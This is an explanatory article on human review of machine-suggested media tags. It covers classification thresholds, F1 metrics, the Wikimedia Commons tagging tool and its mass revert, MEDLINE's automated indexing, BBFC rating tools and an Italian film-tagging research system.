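# Using explanations to help a person confirm or reject the tags a model suggests for films, images and music

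## What does the model suggest, and what does the operator decide?

Tagging means describing films, photographs, songs and other media with short words or phrases from a fixed list, so that people can search a catalogue and software can recommend items from it. Each word or phrase, such as "horse" or "suspenseful", is a tag, which machine-learning papers call a "label". A model can propose tags based on a plot text, an image or a recording. The operator, often a cataloguer or an editor, is the person who then confirms or rejects them. A suggested tag is one that the model has proposed and the operator has not yet confirmed or rejected. Some systems also show an explanation next to the suggestion, such as the plot text with the most influential words in colour.

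In *Folksonomication*, Kar, Maharjan and Solorio (2018) trained a neural network on full-length plot synopses to suggest tags for films. For *The Matrix*, in which a programmer discovers that the world is a simulation controlled by machines and joins the rebels who fight them, the network suggested five tags: thought-provoking, action, sci-fi, suspenseful and mystery. An operator would then confirm or reject each tag separately. "Sci-fi" is easy to confirm, but "mystery" is arguable.

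### Who tags media, and what for

About 30 Netflix employees, some with a background in libraries or information science, choose tags from a list of more than 3,000, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Netflix reels in viewers with three-word hooks* (2024). The most-used tags are "romantic", "exciting" and "suspenseful", and the least used is "Occupation: farmhand". Netflix shows each subscriber three of a title's tags, chosen by viewing history, and also uses tags to fill rows such as "Goofy TV Shows". Executives said that engagement plummeted each time the company removed the tags as an experiment, but gave no figure.

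Elsewhere, volunteers do the tagging. On MovieLens, a film-rating site, users can type any tag they like. *Identifying Films with Noir Characteristics Using Audience's Tags on MovieLens* (2022) reports that 14,592 users had added 1,093,360 tags by late 2019, of which 73,051 were distinct. That is too many for a catalogue, and many are near-duplicates, so someone has to cut the list down. For *MPST* (2018), Kar, Maharjan and colleagues took user tags from MovieLens and the film database IMDb, kept those on at least 100 films, removed those unrelated to plot, and merged the rest by meaning ("suspense" and "tense" both became "suspenseful"). That left 71 tags for 14,828 films.

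Lists for other media fall between these sizes. Boakye, Farfade and colleagues (2016), in *Tag Prediction at Flickr*, reviewed the photo site's 10,000 most popular tags by hand and kept 4,562 for use in search. They dropped tags such as "old" and "fat", for which a wrong suggestion is far worse than a missing one. Experts at the music guide AllMusic work with 188 mood tags, which *Mood Classification Using Listening Data* (2020) used as training data. For news, the standards body IPTC maintains *Media Topics*, a list of over 1,200 subject terms in 13 languages and language variants, which newsrooms can use to file stories and find them again in the archive.

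The usual argument for using a model is coverage, since volunteers add many tags to popular films and few to obscure ones. Kar and colleagues checked roughly 130,000 leading IMDb films and found that about 34% had no tags.

### A separate score for every tag

Many classifiers pick a single class. They convert their raw scores into shares that add up to one, so raising one class's score lowers the other classes' shares, and they return the class with the largest share. This works well for a news item that belongs in exactly one section of the paper, but poorly for *The Matrix*, because being science fiction doesn't make the film any less likely to be suspenseful.

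A multi-label classifier gives each tag its own score $p$ between 0 and 1. Usually it computes $p$ by passing the tag's raw score $s$ through the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and suggests the tag when $p$ reaches that tag's threshold $\tau$. The example numbers below are invented.

| Tag | Score | Threshold | Suggested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| action | 0.91 | 0.50 | yes |
| sci-fi | 0.88 | 0.50 | yes |
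| suspenseful | 0.64 | 0.55 | yes |
| violence | 0.47 | 0.60 | no |
| mystery | 0.38 | 0.30 | yes |
| thought-provoking | 0.31 | 0.25 | yes |
| romantic | 0.12 | 0.45 | no |

The scores add up to far more than one, which is fine, since they are answers to seven different questions. "Violence" outscores "thought-provoking" and still stays off the list because its threshold is higher. Another film might clear twelve thresholds, or none. (The network that tagged *The Matrix* in fact worked differently: it ranked all 71 tags and returned the top three, five or ten. A fixed number is a crude fit for the films in the *MPST* collection, which carry anywhere from one tag to 25.)

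A single threshold of 0.5 may not suit every tag, because a score of 0.4 may be high for a tag with few training examples and low for one with thousands. In *RAPT*, Jayawardena, Wiratunga and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of tuning a separate threshold for each label, using business documents from a waste-management company and 11 labels. For BERT-base, a language model they had fine-tuned on the task, switching from 0.5 to tuned thresholds raised macro-F1, which counts every label equally, from 0.59 to 0.77. Micro-F1, which common labels dominate, rose only from 0.82 to 0.84. For another of their models, per-label thresholds cut micro-F1 from 0.89 to 0.80. A rare tag will usually have few examples to tune on as well, so its threshold is the least reliable.

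Boakye and colleagues adjusted each tag's scores by eye. They looked at photos with a score of around 0.9 for the tag and shifted its scores until the tag was correct for nine in ten of those photos. They found the process cumbersome and error-prone but considered it essential.

The threshold also determines which suggestions the operator sees. A low threshold leaves the operator more wrong suggestions to reject, while a high one removes them along with some correct tags, which an operator who only reviews suggestions will never see.

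### Precision, recall and the two kinds of F1

For a single tag, count the true positives (TP, items where the model suggested the tag and it was right), the false positives (FP, suggested but wrong) and the false negatives (FN, right but not suggested). Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of suggested tags that are correct. Recall is the share of correct tags that the model suggested. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is high only if both are.

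There are two ways to calculate a single F1 score across many tags. Macro-F1 calculates F1 for each tag and takes the unweighted average. Micro-F1 adds up the TP, FP and FN of all the tags, then applies the formula once. The two scores can differ greatly when most tags are rare.

Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 films and five tags. "Murder" belongs on 400 films, and each of the other four belongs on 10. The model finds 300 of the murder films, wrongly suggests "murder" for 100 others, and never suggests any of the rare tags. For "murder", F1 is 600/800 = 0.75. For each rare tag it is 0. Over all tags together there are 300 true positives, 100 false positives and 140 false negatives, so

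$$\text{micro-F1}=\frac{600}{600+100+140}\approx 0.71,\qquad \text{macro-F1}=\frac{0.75+0+0+0+0}{5}=0.15.$$

If the model then improves enough to find 5 of the 10 films for each rare tag, with 5 wrong suggestions per tag, macro-F1 jumps to 0.55. Micro-F1 rises only slightly, to 0.73, so anyone tracking it alone would hardly notice that four of the five tags had started to work.

Real film tags are about this lopsided. In the *MPST* collection, "murder" is on 5,732 films, while "autobiographical" and "non-fiction" are on fewer than 55 each. Kar and colleagues tried a baseline that gives every film the same three most frequent tags. It got a micro-F1 of 29.7 out of 100, against 37.3 for the system they trained. Its average recall per tag was 4.2%, or 3 divided by 71, because it had perfect recall on three tags and zero on the other 68. The same can happen with news labels. In *Discrete Diffusion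 Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) found that one way of prompting a model made it assign the alphabetically first label to every article in a Reuters collection. Asking about each label separately raised macro-F1 from 10.9 to 38.2 and left micro-F1 almost unchanged.

Plain accuracy is worse than either measure. An average film in *MPST* has three of the 71 possible tags, so a model that never suggests any tags is right on about 96% of tag decisions. *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification Performance* (2025), a paper on tagging text with emotions, reports an average accuracy per label of about 97% for a model that got the complete set of labels right on only about 31% of texts.

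All these figures also assume that the reference tags are complete, and often they aren't. Boakye and colleagues found that missing tags were the most common fault in Flickr users' tagging. A correct suggestion that no user had added then counts as a false positive, so the model's measured precision is lower than an operator would find it.

### Facts and judgements

An operator can check the tag "horse" by looking for a horse in the photo, but there is no such test for "suspenseful". In *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021) call a property a soft attribute if it is not a verifiable fact that everyone could agree on and one item can have more of it than another. For each of 60 soft attributes, they asked crowd workers, not professional taggers, to sort films they had seen by whether they had less, about the same or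 more of the attribute compared with a reference film. Agreement on which of two films had more of the attribute was 0.96 for "scary", 0.95 for "violent", 0.89 for "romantic", 0.79 for "boring" and 0.77 for "overrated".

Those numbers are less reassuring than they look. Ties count as agreement, and under the formula that Balog and colleagues give, two people who contradict each other about a pair of films still score 0.5. Most pairs had just two judges, so judges who flipped coins would score about 0.75. If the published figures follow that formula, people agree strongly about "scary" and hardly at all about "overrated". The task was also easier than an operator's in one respect, because two people can agree that one film is more violent than another and still disagree about whether either is violent enough for the tag. One way to avoid this problem is to store a degree, as the MovieLens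 Tag Genome does by rating every film from 0 to 1 on 1,128 tags. *Generation Meets Recommendation* (2018) used those ratings to outline new films. An operator who can only confirm or reject a tag still has to decide how strongly it must apply.

Genre is partly a judgement, though it looks like a fact. *The Freesound Loop Dataset and Annotation Tool* (2020) reports that annotators of short music loops had less than 65% agreement on positive answers for every genre. Netflix's taggers also describe their job differently. One told CBS News that tags are "the cold hard facts" of what is on screen. A former colleague, in Tom's Guide's *Binge-watching Netflix for a living*, recalled using subjective judgement to apply tags such as "quirky" and "pretentious" to characters. When the team discussed adding "cozy", some members thought it was too subjective, and the team put off the decision.

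A rejected tag can mean different things. An operator who rejects "horse" is reporting an error, but one who rejects "suspenseful" may be reporting an error, applying a house rule about how much suspense the tag requires, or expressing personal taste. The record looks the same in each case unless someone has written the rule down.

### Two questions about a suggestion

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's prediction without changing the model. An attribution is an explanation that scores how much each part of the input (a word, a region of an image, a stretch of sound) counts for or against a tag. Each tag needs its own attribution. For "sci-fi" on *The Matrix*, the attribution might give high scores to "simulation" and "machines" and a score near zero to "joins", while for "action" it might give a high score to "fight".

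With an explanation, an operator can ask whether the tag is true of the item and whether the model suggested it for a good reason. The operator answers the first question by watching, reading or listening to the item, and an attribution can help by showing which passage to check. Examining the item can't answer the second question, which is about the model.

The operator may judge a tag and the model's reason for it differently. Suppose the model suggests "mystery" because of the word "discovers". The clue is sensible, but an editor whose catalogue keeps "mystery" for detective stories will still reject the tag. Or suppose it suggests "sci-fi" because the plot text names the lead actor, who has made a lot of science fiction. The tag is correct and the operator should save it, but the model will suggest "sci-fi" for that actor's next romantic drama for the same reason. The catalogue records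 only whether the tag was right, but whether the reason was sound also matters for items the operator hasn't opened yet. Jayawardena and colleagues found a few documents where both the tag and the reason were wrong. These were purchase orders written like friendly emails. The system compares each document with similar past ones, and it had matched these on format, which lowered the score for "purchase order" and raised the score for "email correspondence".

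## Why leave the final decision to a person?

A company with a tagging model could save every tag that clears its threshold and employ nobody to check them. That plan fares worst on rare tags, meaning tags with few training examples, which make up most of a media catalogue's list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tag belongs on 100 items out of 100,000. The model finds 90 of them and wrongly suggests the tag for only 1% of the rest. But 1% of 99,900 is 999, so

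$$\text{precision}=\frac{90}{90+999}\approx 0.08,$$

and anyone searching for the tag would get eleven wrong items for each right one. An operator who rejects the 999 makes the tag usable. A stricter threshold would remove many of them too, but there are only 100 true examples to tune it on.

Giving up on rare tags would make searching harder, because they narrow a search much more than common ones do. In a collection of 1,000 films, searching by a tag that applies to 10 of them leaves only those 10 to look through, compared with 400 for a more common tag. In *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons*, Yu and McDonald (2026) interviewed contributors to Commons, the free media library that serves Wikipedia. One contributor made a similar point, saying that photographs of unknown people's faces are easy to find anywhere, but an image of one particular moment is hard to find.

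Many tags are also matters of judgement, and not only ones like "suspenseful". Another interviewee had photographed a Putnam's jumping spider. The photo also shows a jumping spider, a spider, an animal, eyes, legs and a leaf. A model could be right about all seven, and someone would still have to decide which of them the catalogue should keep. (Once people have agreed on a rule such as "only the most specific", software can apply it, so this argument is strongest for tags where nobody can write the rule down.)

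The operator also knows things the file doesn't show. One Commons contributor had uploaded a picture of a historical moment in 1995 and could name the men in it. Another described an 1880s drawing of Aston Lower Grounds. "Birmingham" would be the wrong tag because the place wasn't part of the city then, although it is now, and the drawing alone doesn't show that. This argument is weaker than it used to be, because a model that reads text could use what volunteers have already recorded. The drawing's Commons categories, for example, included its decade and the book it came from. The operator's advantage is therefore limited to what nobody has written down.

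The last argument is about responsibility. A parent who complains about a film's age rating wants an answer from someone who can defend the rating or change it. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which rates films in the UK, now has an AI tool that flags violence, nudity and language, but its own staff decide the final rating. Still, an organisation can take responsibility for a catalogue without a person deciding every entry, as long as it checks the process and corrects mistakes.

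### What the operator costs, and what can go wrong

Commons holds over 118 million files. At ten suggestions per file and three seconds per suggestion, reviewing them all once would take nearly a million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 600 people. Three seconds is a guess and is probably too low for tags that need any thought.

People are also inconsistent. Yu and McDonald's interviewees described "edit wars", in which Commons contributors deleted tags they disagreed with. One complained that other people kept adding "Seattle" to pictures of, for example, a tree. A trained classifier gives the same file the same score each time. The score may be wrong, but the classifier's mistakes tend to follow a pattern, and an engineer who finds the pattern can often fix thousands of them at once.

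The most serious objection is that confirming tags can become a formality. Let $p$ be the share of suggestions that are correct, $a$ the share of correct suggestions that the operator accepts, and $r$ the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. Then

$$\text{precision of the saved tags}=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)(1-r)}.$$

If a model's suggestions are right 60% of the time and an operator accepts 95% of the right ones, the precision of the saved tags depends on how many wrong suggestions the operator rejects. If the operator rejects 80% of them, 88% of the saved tags are correct. If the operator rejects only 20%, the figure is 64%. The second operator costs about as much as the first but improves precision by only four points, while discarding one correct tag in twenty. The saved tags also now carry a person's approval, which gives colleagues less reason to check them again. An operator may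 reject so few wrong suggestions because of overreliance, which means accepting a wrong suggestion because the model made it, or because they don't know what the tag is supposed to mean.

### Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons

Until September 2023, Commons had a tool that left every final decision to a person. After a waiting period, the tool sent uploaded images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. Google's model used only the pixels, not the title, description or categories. It returned labels, each with an identifier from Google's own database of concepts. The tool matched each identifier to an entry in Wikidata, the database that Wikimedia's projects share. Wikidata entries have names in many languages, so contributors who had no language in common could review the same suggestion.

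In Wikimedia Commons' *Computer-aided tagging designs*, a contributor saw up to ten suggested tags below an image, clicked the ones to accept and pressed "Publish". The tool saved only the tags the contributor had confirmed, as "depicts" statements, which record what an image shows.

According to Wikimedia Commons' *Structured data/Computer-aided tagging*, 5,809 people had used the tool on 341,957 files by February 2022, which is under 0.3% of the files Commons holds today. For 72% of those files, the person who confirmed the tags had also uploaded the image, and so was unusually well placed to know things about it that weren't visible.

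The results were still poor. Experienced contributors were complaining about vague and irrelevant tags by February 2020, and in June 2023 a senior director at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Commons, acknowledged the complaints. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[XL] Evaluate 'depicts' annotations added via CAT* records that in the Foundation's subsequent check, one rater took a random sample of 1,000 tags that people had confirmed in 2023 and judged 734 of them bad, 180 acceptable and 86 good. The Foundation switched the tool off on 20 September.

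The rater gave reasons for nearly all the bad tags. The check did not involve explanations, so the last column below is inference about whether an attribution, such as a highlighted region of the image, might have stopped the operator from accepting the tag.

| Why the tag was bad | Tags | Would an attribution have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The image is a scan of text | 218 | No |
| The thing is there, but only incidentally ("road surface" for a car) | 149 | Sometimes, by showing how small the region is |
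| The thing is not in the image | 112 | Yes, if the operator looked |
| Too general to be useful ("blue" for the sky) | 90 | No |
| Abstract or invisible ("happiness") | 60 | Sometimes |
| The image already has a more specific tag ("plant" after "oak") | 50 | No |
| Part of something already tagged ("tire" after "car") | 25 | No |
| Wrong sense of the word (the mathematical "slope" for a hill) | 18 | Probably not |
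| Only part of the thing is visible (an aeroplane's wing) | 2 | Perhaps |

Only 112 of the 734 bad tags, about 15%, named something that wasn't in the image. Even then, the people who accepted the tag could see the whole image, so to help, an explanation would have had to make them look harder at it. For the "slope" errors, an attribution would highlight the hillside and look sensible, because the mistake was in choosing the database entry, not in reading the image.

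Filtering out bad suggestions in advance wouldn't have fixed the tool. The rater calculated that removing every scan, every abstract tag and the tag "slope" would still have left 438 bad tags out of 704, or 62%. The project had promised on its page to exclude scanned book pages, so the scans shouldn't have been there.

A commenter on the same page thought this standard for bad tags was too harsh. They read the rules as allowing tags for incidental objects, abstract concepts and general terms like "blue", which raised the number of good tags from 86 to 425. Another commenter replied that the consensus on Commons was clearly against such tags. Two people could therefore agree on what every picture showed and still rate either 9% or 43% of the tags as good, depending on how they read the rules. Anyone confirming tags with the tool faced the same uncertainty.

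The sample also contained only tags that people had accepted, so it doesn't show how many worse suggestions they had rejected. The rater didn't score tags that people had typed in by hand, which may have had some of the same faults. Still, the check shows that a rule requiring human confirmation let through a great many tags that the Foundation itself didn't want.

Cleaning up also took so much work that nobody tried to do it tag by tag. Wikimedia Commons' *User:SchlurcherBot/Mass revert computer-aided tagging* reports that, after a community discussion, a bot reverted 1,291,250 of the 1,488,983 edits made with the tool (86.7%). This percentage isn't an error rate, because the bot removed tags without checking whether they were correct and left in place those added by administrators and certain other trusted users. If 8.6% of the removed tags were good, as in the Foundation's sample, the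 bot deleted roughly 110,000 good tags.

### "Depicts green"

To find out what had gone wrong, Yu and McDonald analysed 595 comments by 160 users on 11 wiki pages and, in late 2024, interviewed 16 of the commenters. They showed the interviewees images from their own recent uploads, along with tags from Google's service, and asked which tags they would accept.

They identified seven problems. The Foundation wanted better general search, while many contributors wanted a specialised educational collection. Nobody had clearly defined "depicts". Newcomers found it hard to apply the concept with the tool, and some assumed that more tags were better. The tool did not use the categories that volunteers had built over about twenty years. It used one generic model for everything from flags to birds. Contributors could not discuss a tag in the tool before saving it. The tags people added hardly improved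 Commons' search, so many lost interest.

A more accurate model would have solved few of these problems. The evidence is qualitative and comes mostly from experienced contributors who cared enough to comment, so it can't establish how common each problem was. Yu and McDonald also point out that they couldn't reach people who had given up on Commons after a bad experience with the tool.

One interviewee's example shows why the definition mattered. The tool suggested "green" for a mostly green photo of the countryside, the user accepted it, and Commons then recorded that the photo depicted green. The interviewee didn't blame the user, since people had reasonably assumed that the tool was designed to collect the tags Commons wanted.

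An explanation can make a user more confident in accepting a tag that describes the picture correctly but doesn't suit the purpose of the tag. Suppose a model suggests "green" for a photo of grass and trees. An attribution would highlight the grass and trees, which are the right evidence for the colour, so the user would see a convincing reason to click "accept". If the model had suggested "golf course" for the same photo, highlighting a large area of plain grass, with no flag or bunker, might well have made the user reconsider, because that tag would be wrong about the picture itself.

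It would have been more useful to put a sentence next to the suggestion explaining that "depicts" is for the main things an image shows. The same interviewee proposed more thorough training, based on a project in which volunteers identify geological features in NASA images of Mars. Newcomers to that project first practise on images with known answers, and the software explains each wrong choice before they can move on to new images.

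The Foundation's original design brief, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Computer-aided tagging*, describes a casual uploader who wants to tag images "with as little effort as possible". That is a reasonable wish, but a tool built around it is unlikely to get careful decisions. After the tool was removed, the Foundation moved the "depicts" field to the page of the upload form where people describe their file. The share of files with such tags rose from under 10% to about 25%, according to a later task on Wikimedia Phabricator. Moving the field greatly increased coverage, but this doesn't establish that the new tags are any better.

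Contributors may also have deliberately chosen some of the tags the rater marked down. One contributor said that if they weren't sure a garment was a salwar kameez, they would tag it "cloth" and hope that someone who knew Indian fashion would correct it. This person didn't see confirming a tag as the final decision, but the tool treated it as one because it couldn't mark a tag as provisional.

### MEDLINE took the person out of most decisions

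The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) has gone much further with automation. Its MEDLINE database labels biomedical articles with terms from a fixed list, the Medical Subject Headings. Each article gets several terms, so this is a multi-label task like media tagging, though the model's input is titles and abstracts, and most terms name a topic rather than a mood.

People did all of MEDLINE's indexing until 2011, and from 2002 they had software that suggested terms. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, reviewed 64 publications on what followed. Some experienced indexers ignored the suggestions or used them only to check that they hadn't missed a major topic. By 2007, less experienced indexers appeared to rely on them heavily. Human indexers had also long been inconsistent with one another.

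MEDLINE switched to automated indexing because of the volume of articles. It was adding 1.4 million records a year by 2022, and articles indexed entirely by people took an average of 145 days in the 2021 financial year, according to the National Library of Medicine. Since April 2022, software has indexed every journal, usually within a day. A doctor searching for recent trials may be better served by articles indexed promptly with a few wrong terms than by waiting five months for perfect indexing.

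A neural network replaced the earlier rule-based system in 2024. NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) compares the two on about 40,000 articles. Overall F1 rose from 58% to 74%. It rose from 67% to 88% for publication types, such as "clinical trial", and from 62% to 87% for "check tags", a small set of routine terms such as "Male" and "Female". An F1 of 74% doesn't mean that a quarter of the terms are wrong, because a second indexer might have agreed with the model where the first did not.

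Automated indexing makes mistakes that no person would. NLM's announcement says that the new model won't file an article under "Elephants" just because it mentions the elephant in the room. But Giustini and colleagues cite a study of 1,705 records in which "apple" was a figure of speech or part of a name, and the model had assigned the term for the apple tree to 135 of them, or 8%. They also report that librarians found an earlier version more inclined to assign "Male" than "Female". They conclude that automated indexing doesn't yet fully match human indexing.

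People still review roughly a third of the articles that the National Library of Medicine (NLM) indexes automatically. They concentrate on genes and proteins, clinical trials and terms known to be ambiguous, and also check random sets, so the share reviewed isn't the share with errors. Each record is marked "Automated" or "Curated", and users can search by these markers. Indexers also refine the algorithm and expand the list of terms, according to NLM's *Controlled Vocabulary Services Program*.

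One likely reason this worked so much better than the tool on Commons is that NLM trained its model on millions of its own records, which people had indexed under its own rules. Google's model had learned nothing from Commons contributors about what they wanted. NLM's automation therefore depends on decades of human decisions, and people have to keep making them. When NLM adds a term to the list, the model has no past records to learn it from, so, as Giustini and colleagues note, people have to apply it first.

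### Film ratings in 2026

Film classification is similar to media tagging, and the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) has kept people in charge of the result. An early version of its software was 80% accurate at identifying content issues and might cut the time needed by 60%, according to Advanced Television's *BBFC, AWS collaborate on AI project* (2023). The BBFC first used an AI tool on the whole HBO Max catalogue, before the service launched in the UK in March 2026. The trade magazine Broadcast reports that the BBFC had tested the tool on nine key content issues, such as violence, nudity and language.

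The BBFC says that the job took six months and would otherwise have taken about 1,570 working days of its Compliance Officers' time. Six months has about 125 working days, so 13 officers could have done the job in the same time without AI. How much work the tool saved therefore depends on how many officers used it.

It makes sense for software to flag content and for a person to decide the rating. An officer can quickly check a claim such as "There is a fight 40 minutes in", but how the fight affects the rating depends on published guidelines, context and tone. Mira, a tool the BBFC has been developing with a government grant of nearly £1 million, records when each issue occurs and how strong and severe it is. Like an attribution, a timestamp takes the reviewer to the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the model rated a scene as severe.

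The BBFC has also tried dividing the work the other way round. In a pilot of a system named CLEARD (BBFC, 2025), an expert watches the film once and records their judgement of what is in it, and software then works out age ratings for several countries by applying each country's standards.

The BBFC has stopped making many of the rating decisions itself. Netflix has produced its own BBFC ratings for over five years, and Amazon's Prime Video moved to the same arrangement in July 2025 after a year's pilot. The BBFC trains Prime Video's staff and audits their ratings. It expects HBO Max to start rating future releases in-house too. The BBFC takes responsibility for these decisions by auditing them, though it is auditing another company's process and not a model acting alone.

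### Automating one tag at a time

The tags on the list don't all need the same policy. One of Yu and McDonald's interviewees suggested starting with fireworks. Commons has 30,000 to 40,000 pictures of them, and about ten colours would cover them all. The interviewee guessed that software would get 95% right, and saw no reason to spend volunteers' time on it. So "green" may be a good tag to automate for fireworks, even though it was a poor one for the countryside. Policies may therefore have to differ by kind of item as well as by tag.

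To decide whether a tag qualifies, an operator can check a random sample of the model's suggestions for it. Suppose all $n$ of them turn out to be correct. If the true error rate were $\varepsilon$, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. That chance drops below 5% once

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{3}{\varepsilon}.$$

It takes 59 correct suggestions in a row to be reasonably confident that a tag's error rate is under 5%, and 299 to be reasonably confident that it is under 1%. A tag that the model has suggested only ten times can't meet either threshold, even if all ten suggestions were correct. Rare tags therefore stay with the operator, and these are the tags for which the case for a human decision was already strongest. Checking suggestions reveals only wrong tags, not missing ones, so the catalogue would need a separate check for items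 where the model missed the tag.

How low is low enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let $q$ be the tag's error rate, $L$ the cost of saving a wrong tag, $c$ the cost of checking one suggestion, and $r$, as before, the share of wrong suggestions that operators reject. Ignoring correct tags that operators reject by mistake, checking is worthwhile when

$$q\,r\,L>c.$$

If a check costs 5 pence, a wrong tag costs £2 and operators catch 80% of errors, they should check any tag with an error rate above about 3%. If they catch only 20%, the break-even point rises to 12.5%, and below that the money is better spent on improving the model or the definition of the tag. When a mistake is very costly, as with an age rating, checking is worthwhile even if errors are rare. This may be why NLM's reviewers check publication types such as clinical trials, which people search for constantly, even though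 these are among the terms its model handles best.

A term with a low average error rate can also have errors concentrated in one kind of case. The apple-tree term may be accurate on most articles and still go wrong whenever "apple" is part of a name, which is a reason to keep checking known ambiguities after automating a term. Random checks need to continue too, because the error rate may change as the catalogue does. The model that suggests "sci-fi" because of an actor's name would easily pass a test on a catalogue full of that actor's space films. If the company then bought ten of the actor's romantic dramas, the software would save the wrong tags without an operator seeing them first.

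## How does a film-tagging system with explanations work?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at Italy's National Research Council and their colleagues developed a system that suggests tags for films, and proposed using explanations to help the operator review the suggestions. Experts usually tagged films by hand, which the group considered slow, subjective and prone to error. *Towards Extreme Multi-Label Classification of Multimedia Content* (Minici, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier step by step. This version doesn't produce explanations, but its design determines what an explanation would have to account for.

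The group collected 5,595 films and 85 tags from open sources such as Wikipedia and the film database TMDB. On average, a film has 2.82 tags and a plot text of 71 words. The tags range from genres such as "drama", which are on far more films, to narrower ones such as "small town", "time travel" and "death penalty". Some tags are near-duplicates, such as "war" and "wartime" or "animation" and "cartoon", so an operator would need a rule for choosing between them.

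### From a plot to about 12 possible tags

The system converts the plot into a list of numbers, uses those numbers to place the film in a group of similar films, and then scores the tags that occur in that group.

For the conversion, the researchers used BERT, a language model pre-trained on Wikipedia pages. Averaging the output of its last four layers gives one vector (a list of numbers) per plot. Without further training, two plots might get similar vectors just because both take place in Georgia. The researchers wanted films with similar tags to get similar vectors, so they trained BERT further with a triplet loss. Each training example consists of three films: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ that resembles it in its tags, and a negative $n$ that doesn't. The usual form of the loss is

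$$L=\max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors and $m$ is a fixed margin. The loss falls to zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least $m$. If the anchor is *The Matrix*, the positive *Blade Runner* and the negative *Notting Hill*, training moves the two science-fiction films closer together and *Notting Hill* further away. When films have several tags each, similarity is a matter of degree, so the researchers adapted the loss and excluded any negative that shared more tags with the anchor than the positive did.

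Triplets also provide more training examples from a small data set. If 70 training films have a tag, an ordinary classifier gets 70 positive examples, while triplet training gets up to 70 × 69 = 4,830 pairs of anchor and positive. The pairs still come from the same 70 plots, so they won't correct a bias in those plots, such as all of them being set in prisons.

The researchers then divided the films into 20 clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each film to the nearest of 20 centres, moves each centre to the average of its films, and repeats. They chose 20 by trial. Clusters have about 12 different tags on average. A new film joins the cluster with the nearest centre.

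Each cluster has its own small neural network, a multi-label classifier for that cluster's tags. To stop common tags from dominating, the researchers trained these networks with a class-balanced loss. It multiplies the error on a tag by a weight

$$w\propto\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{\,n}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of training examples with that tag and $\beta$ is a constant just below 1. The idea is that the thousandth drama teaches the network less than the tenth did, so a tag's "effective" number of examples grows more slowly than its actual number. With $\beta=0.999$, for example, a tag with 100 examples gets about 6.6 times the weight of a tag with 1,000. Weighting by the plain count would make it 10 times.

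Splitting the task this way makes it easier because each network chooses from about 12 tags instead of 85, but it also splits the training data. The researchers trained on 70% of the films, or about 3,900, an average of fewer than 200 per cluster.

It also means a film can only receive tags from its own cluster. Suppose a comedy about a couple who rob banks is put in a cluster of romantic comedies, none of which has the tag "bank robbery". The system can't suggest that tag, however clearly the plot describes a robbery. The network doesn't compute a score for it, so there is no score for an explanation to break down.

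### What the scores mean for an operator

The researchers tested three versions on the remaining 30% of the films.

| Version | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.176 | 0.025 |
| BERT trained with triplet loss | 0.498 | 0.163 |
| Full system, with clusters and small networks | 0.507 | 0.253 |

Triplet loss accounts for nearly all the improvement in micro-F1. The clusters and small networks hardly changed micro-F1 but raised macro-F1 by more than half, so they mainly helped rare tags. The comparison doesn't show whether the clusters or the class-balanced loss contributed more, because the full system adds both at once.

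Plain BERT's macro-F1 of 0.025 across 85 tags is what a model would get if it had an F1 of 0.7 on three tags and zero on the other 82. It was therefore close to useless except on a few common genres. It may also have been a weaker baseline than necessary. Minici and colleagues don't mention tuning a separate threshold for each tag, a step that greatly improved BERT's macro-F1 in Jayawardena and colleagues' tests.

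The full system is much better, but its average F1 of 0.253 is still low, and the operator's job depends on which kind of error is responsible. A tag has an F1 of 0.25 if all its suggestions are correct but the system finds only one in seven of the films that should have it. The operator then has almost nothing to reject, but most of those films go untagged. The F1 is the same if the system finds every one of those films but six in seven of its suggestions are wrong. The operator then spends most of the time rejecting suggestions, and an explanation that quickly exposed the wrong ones would be valuable. Minici and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so an employer can't tell from their results which job to expect. Common genres probably score well above the average, so a typical rare tag would score below it.

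### Adding explanations and images

The version above takes only text, but the group planned to add posters and trailers later. In *Learning and Explanation of Extreme Multi-Label Deep Classification Models for Media Content* (2022), Minici, Pisani and Guarascio added tools that explain the model's predictions to help the operator label content. The paper's keywords include image analysis. In *Exploiting Deep Learning and Explanation Methods for Movie Tag Prediction* (2023), Coppolillo, Guarascio and colleagues also used post-hoc explanations to help the operator understand the predictions. By 2024, the group had tested, on two real cases, a version that combined several types of input and offered explanations to the expert.

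The abstracts of these three papers mention experiments on real data, but they don't mention a test in which operators tagged films with and without explanations. A classifier can predict tags accurately even if its explanations help nobody, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the explanations help operators.

Highlighted words may not save much time on this collection. Most people can read 71 words in under half a minute, so an operator could read the whole plot. Highlights would be more useful for showing why the model suggested a tag, especially if it relied on a place name or an actor. They would also save more time on a full-length synopsis.

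### Who judged the explanations?

*Interpretable video tag recommendation with multimedia deep learning framework* (Yang and Lin, 2021) describes a system that suggests tags to people uploading videos to a sharing platform. The system takes text and images, and highlights the words and parts of the image that contributed most to each suggested tag. It finds these using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a tag's score back through the network to the input. Yang and Lin conclude from a case study and a user study that the system explains its tags effectively. Their abstract doesn't state how many people took part in the user study, what they had to do, or whether anyone judged the same tags without highlights.

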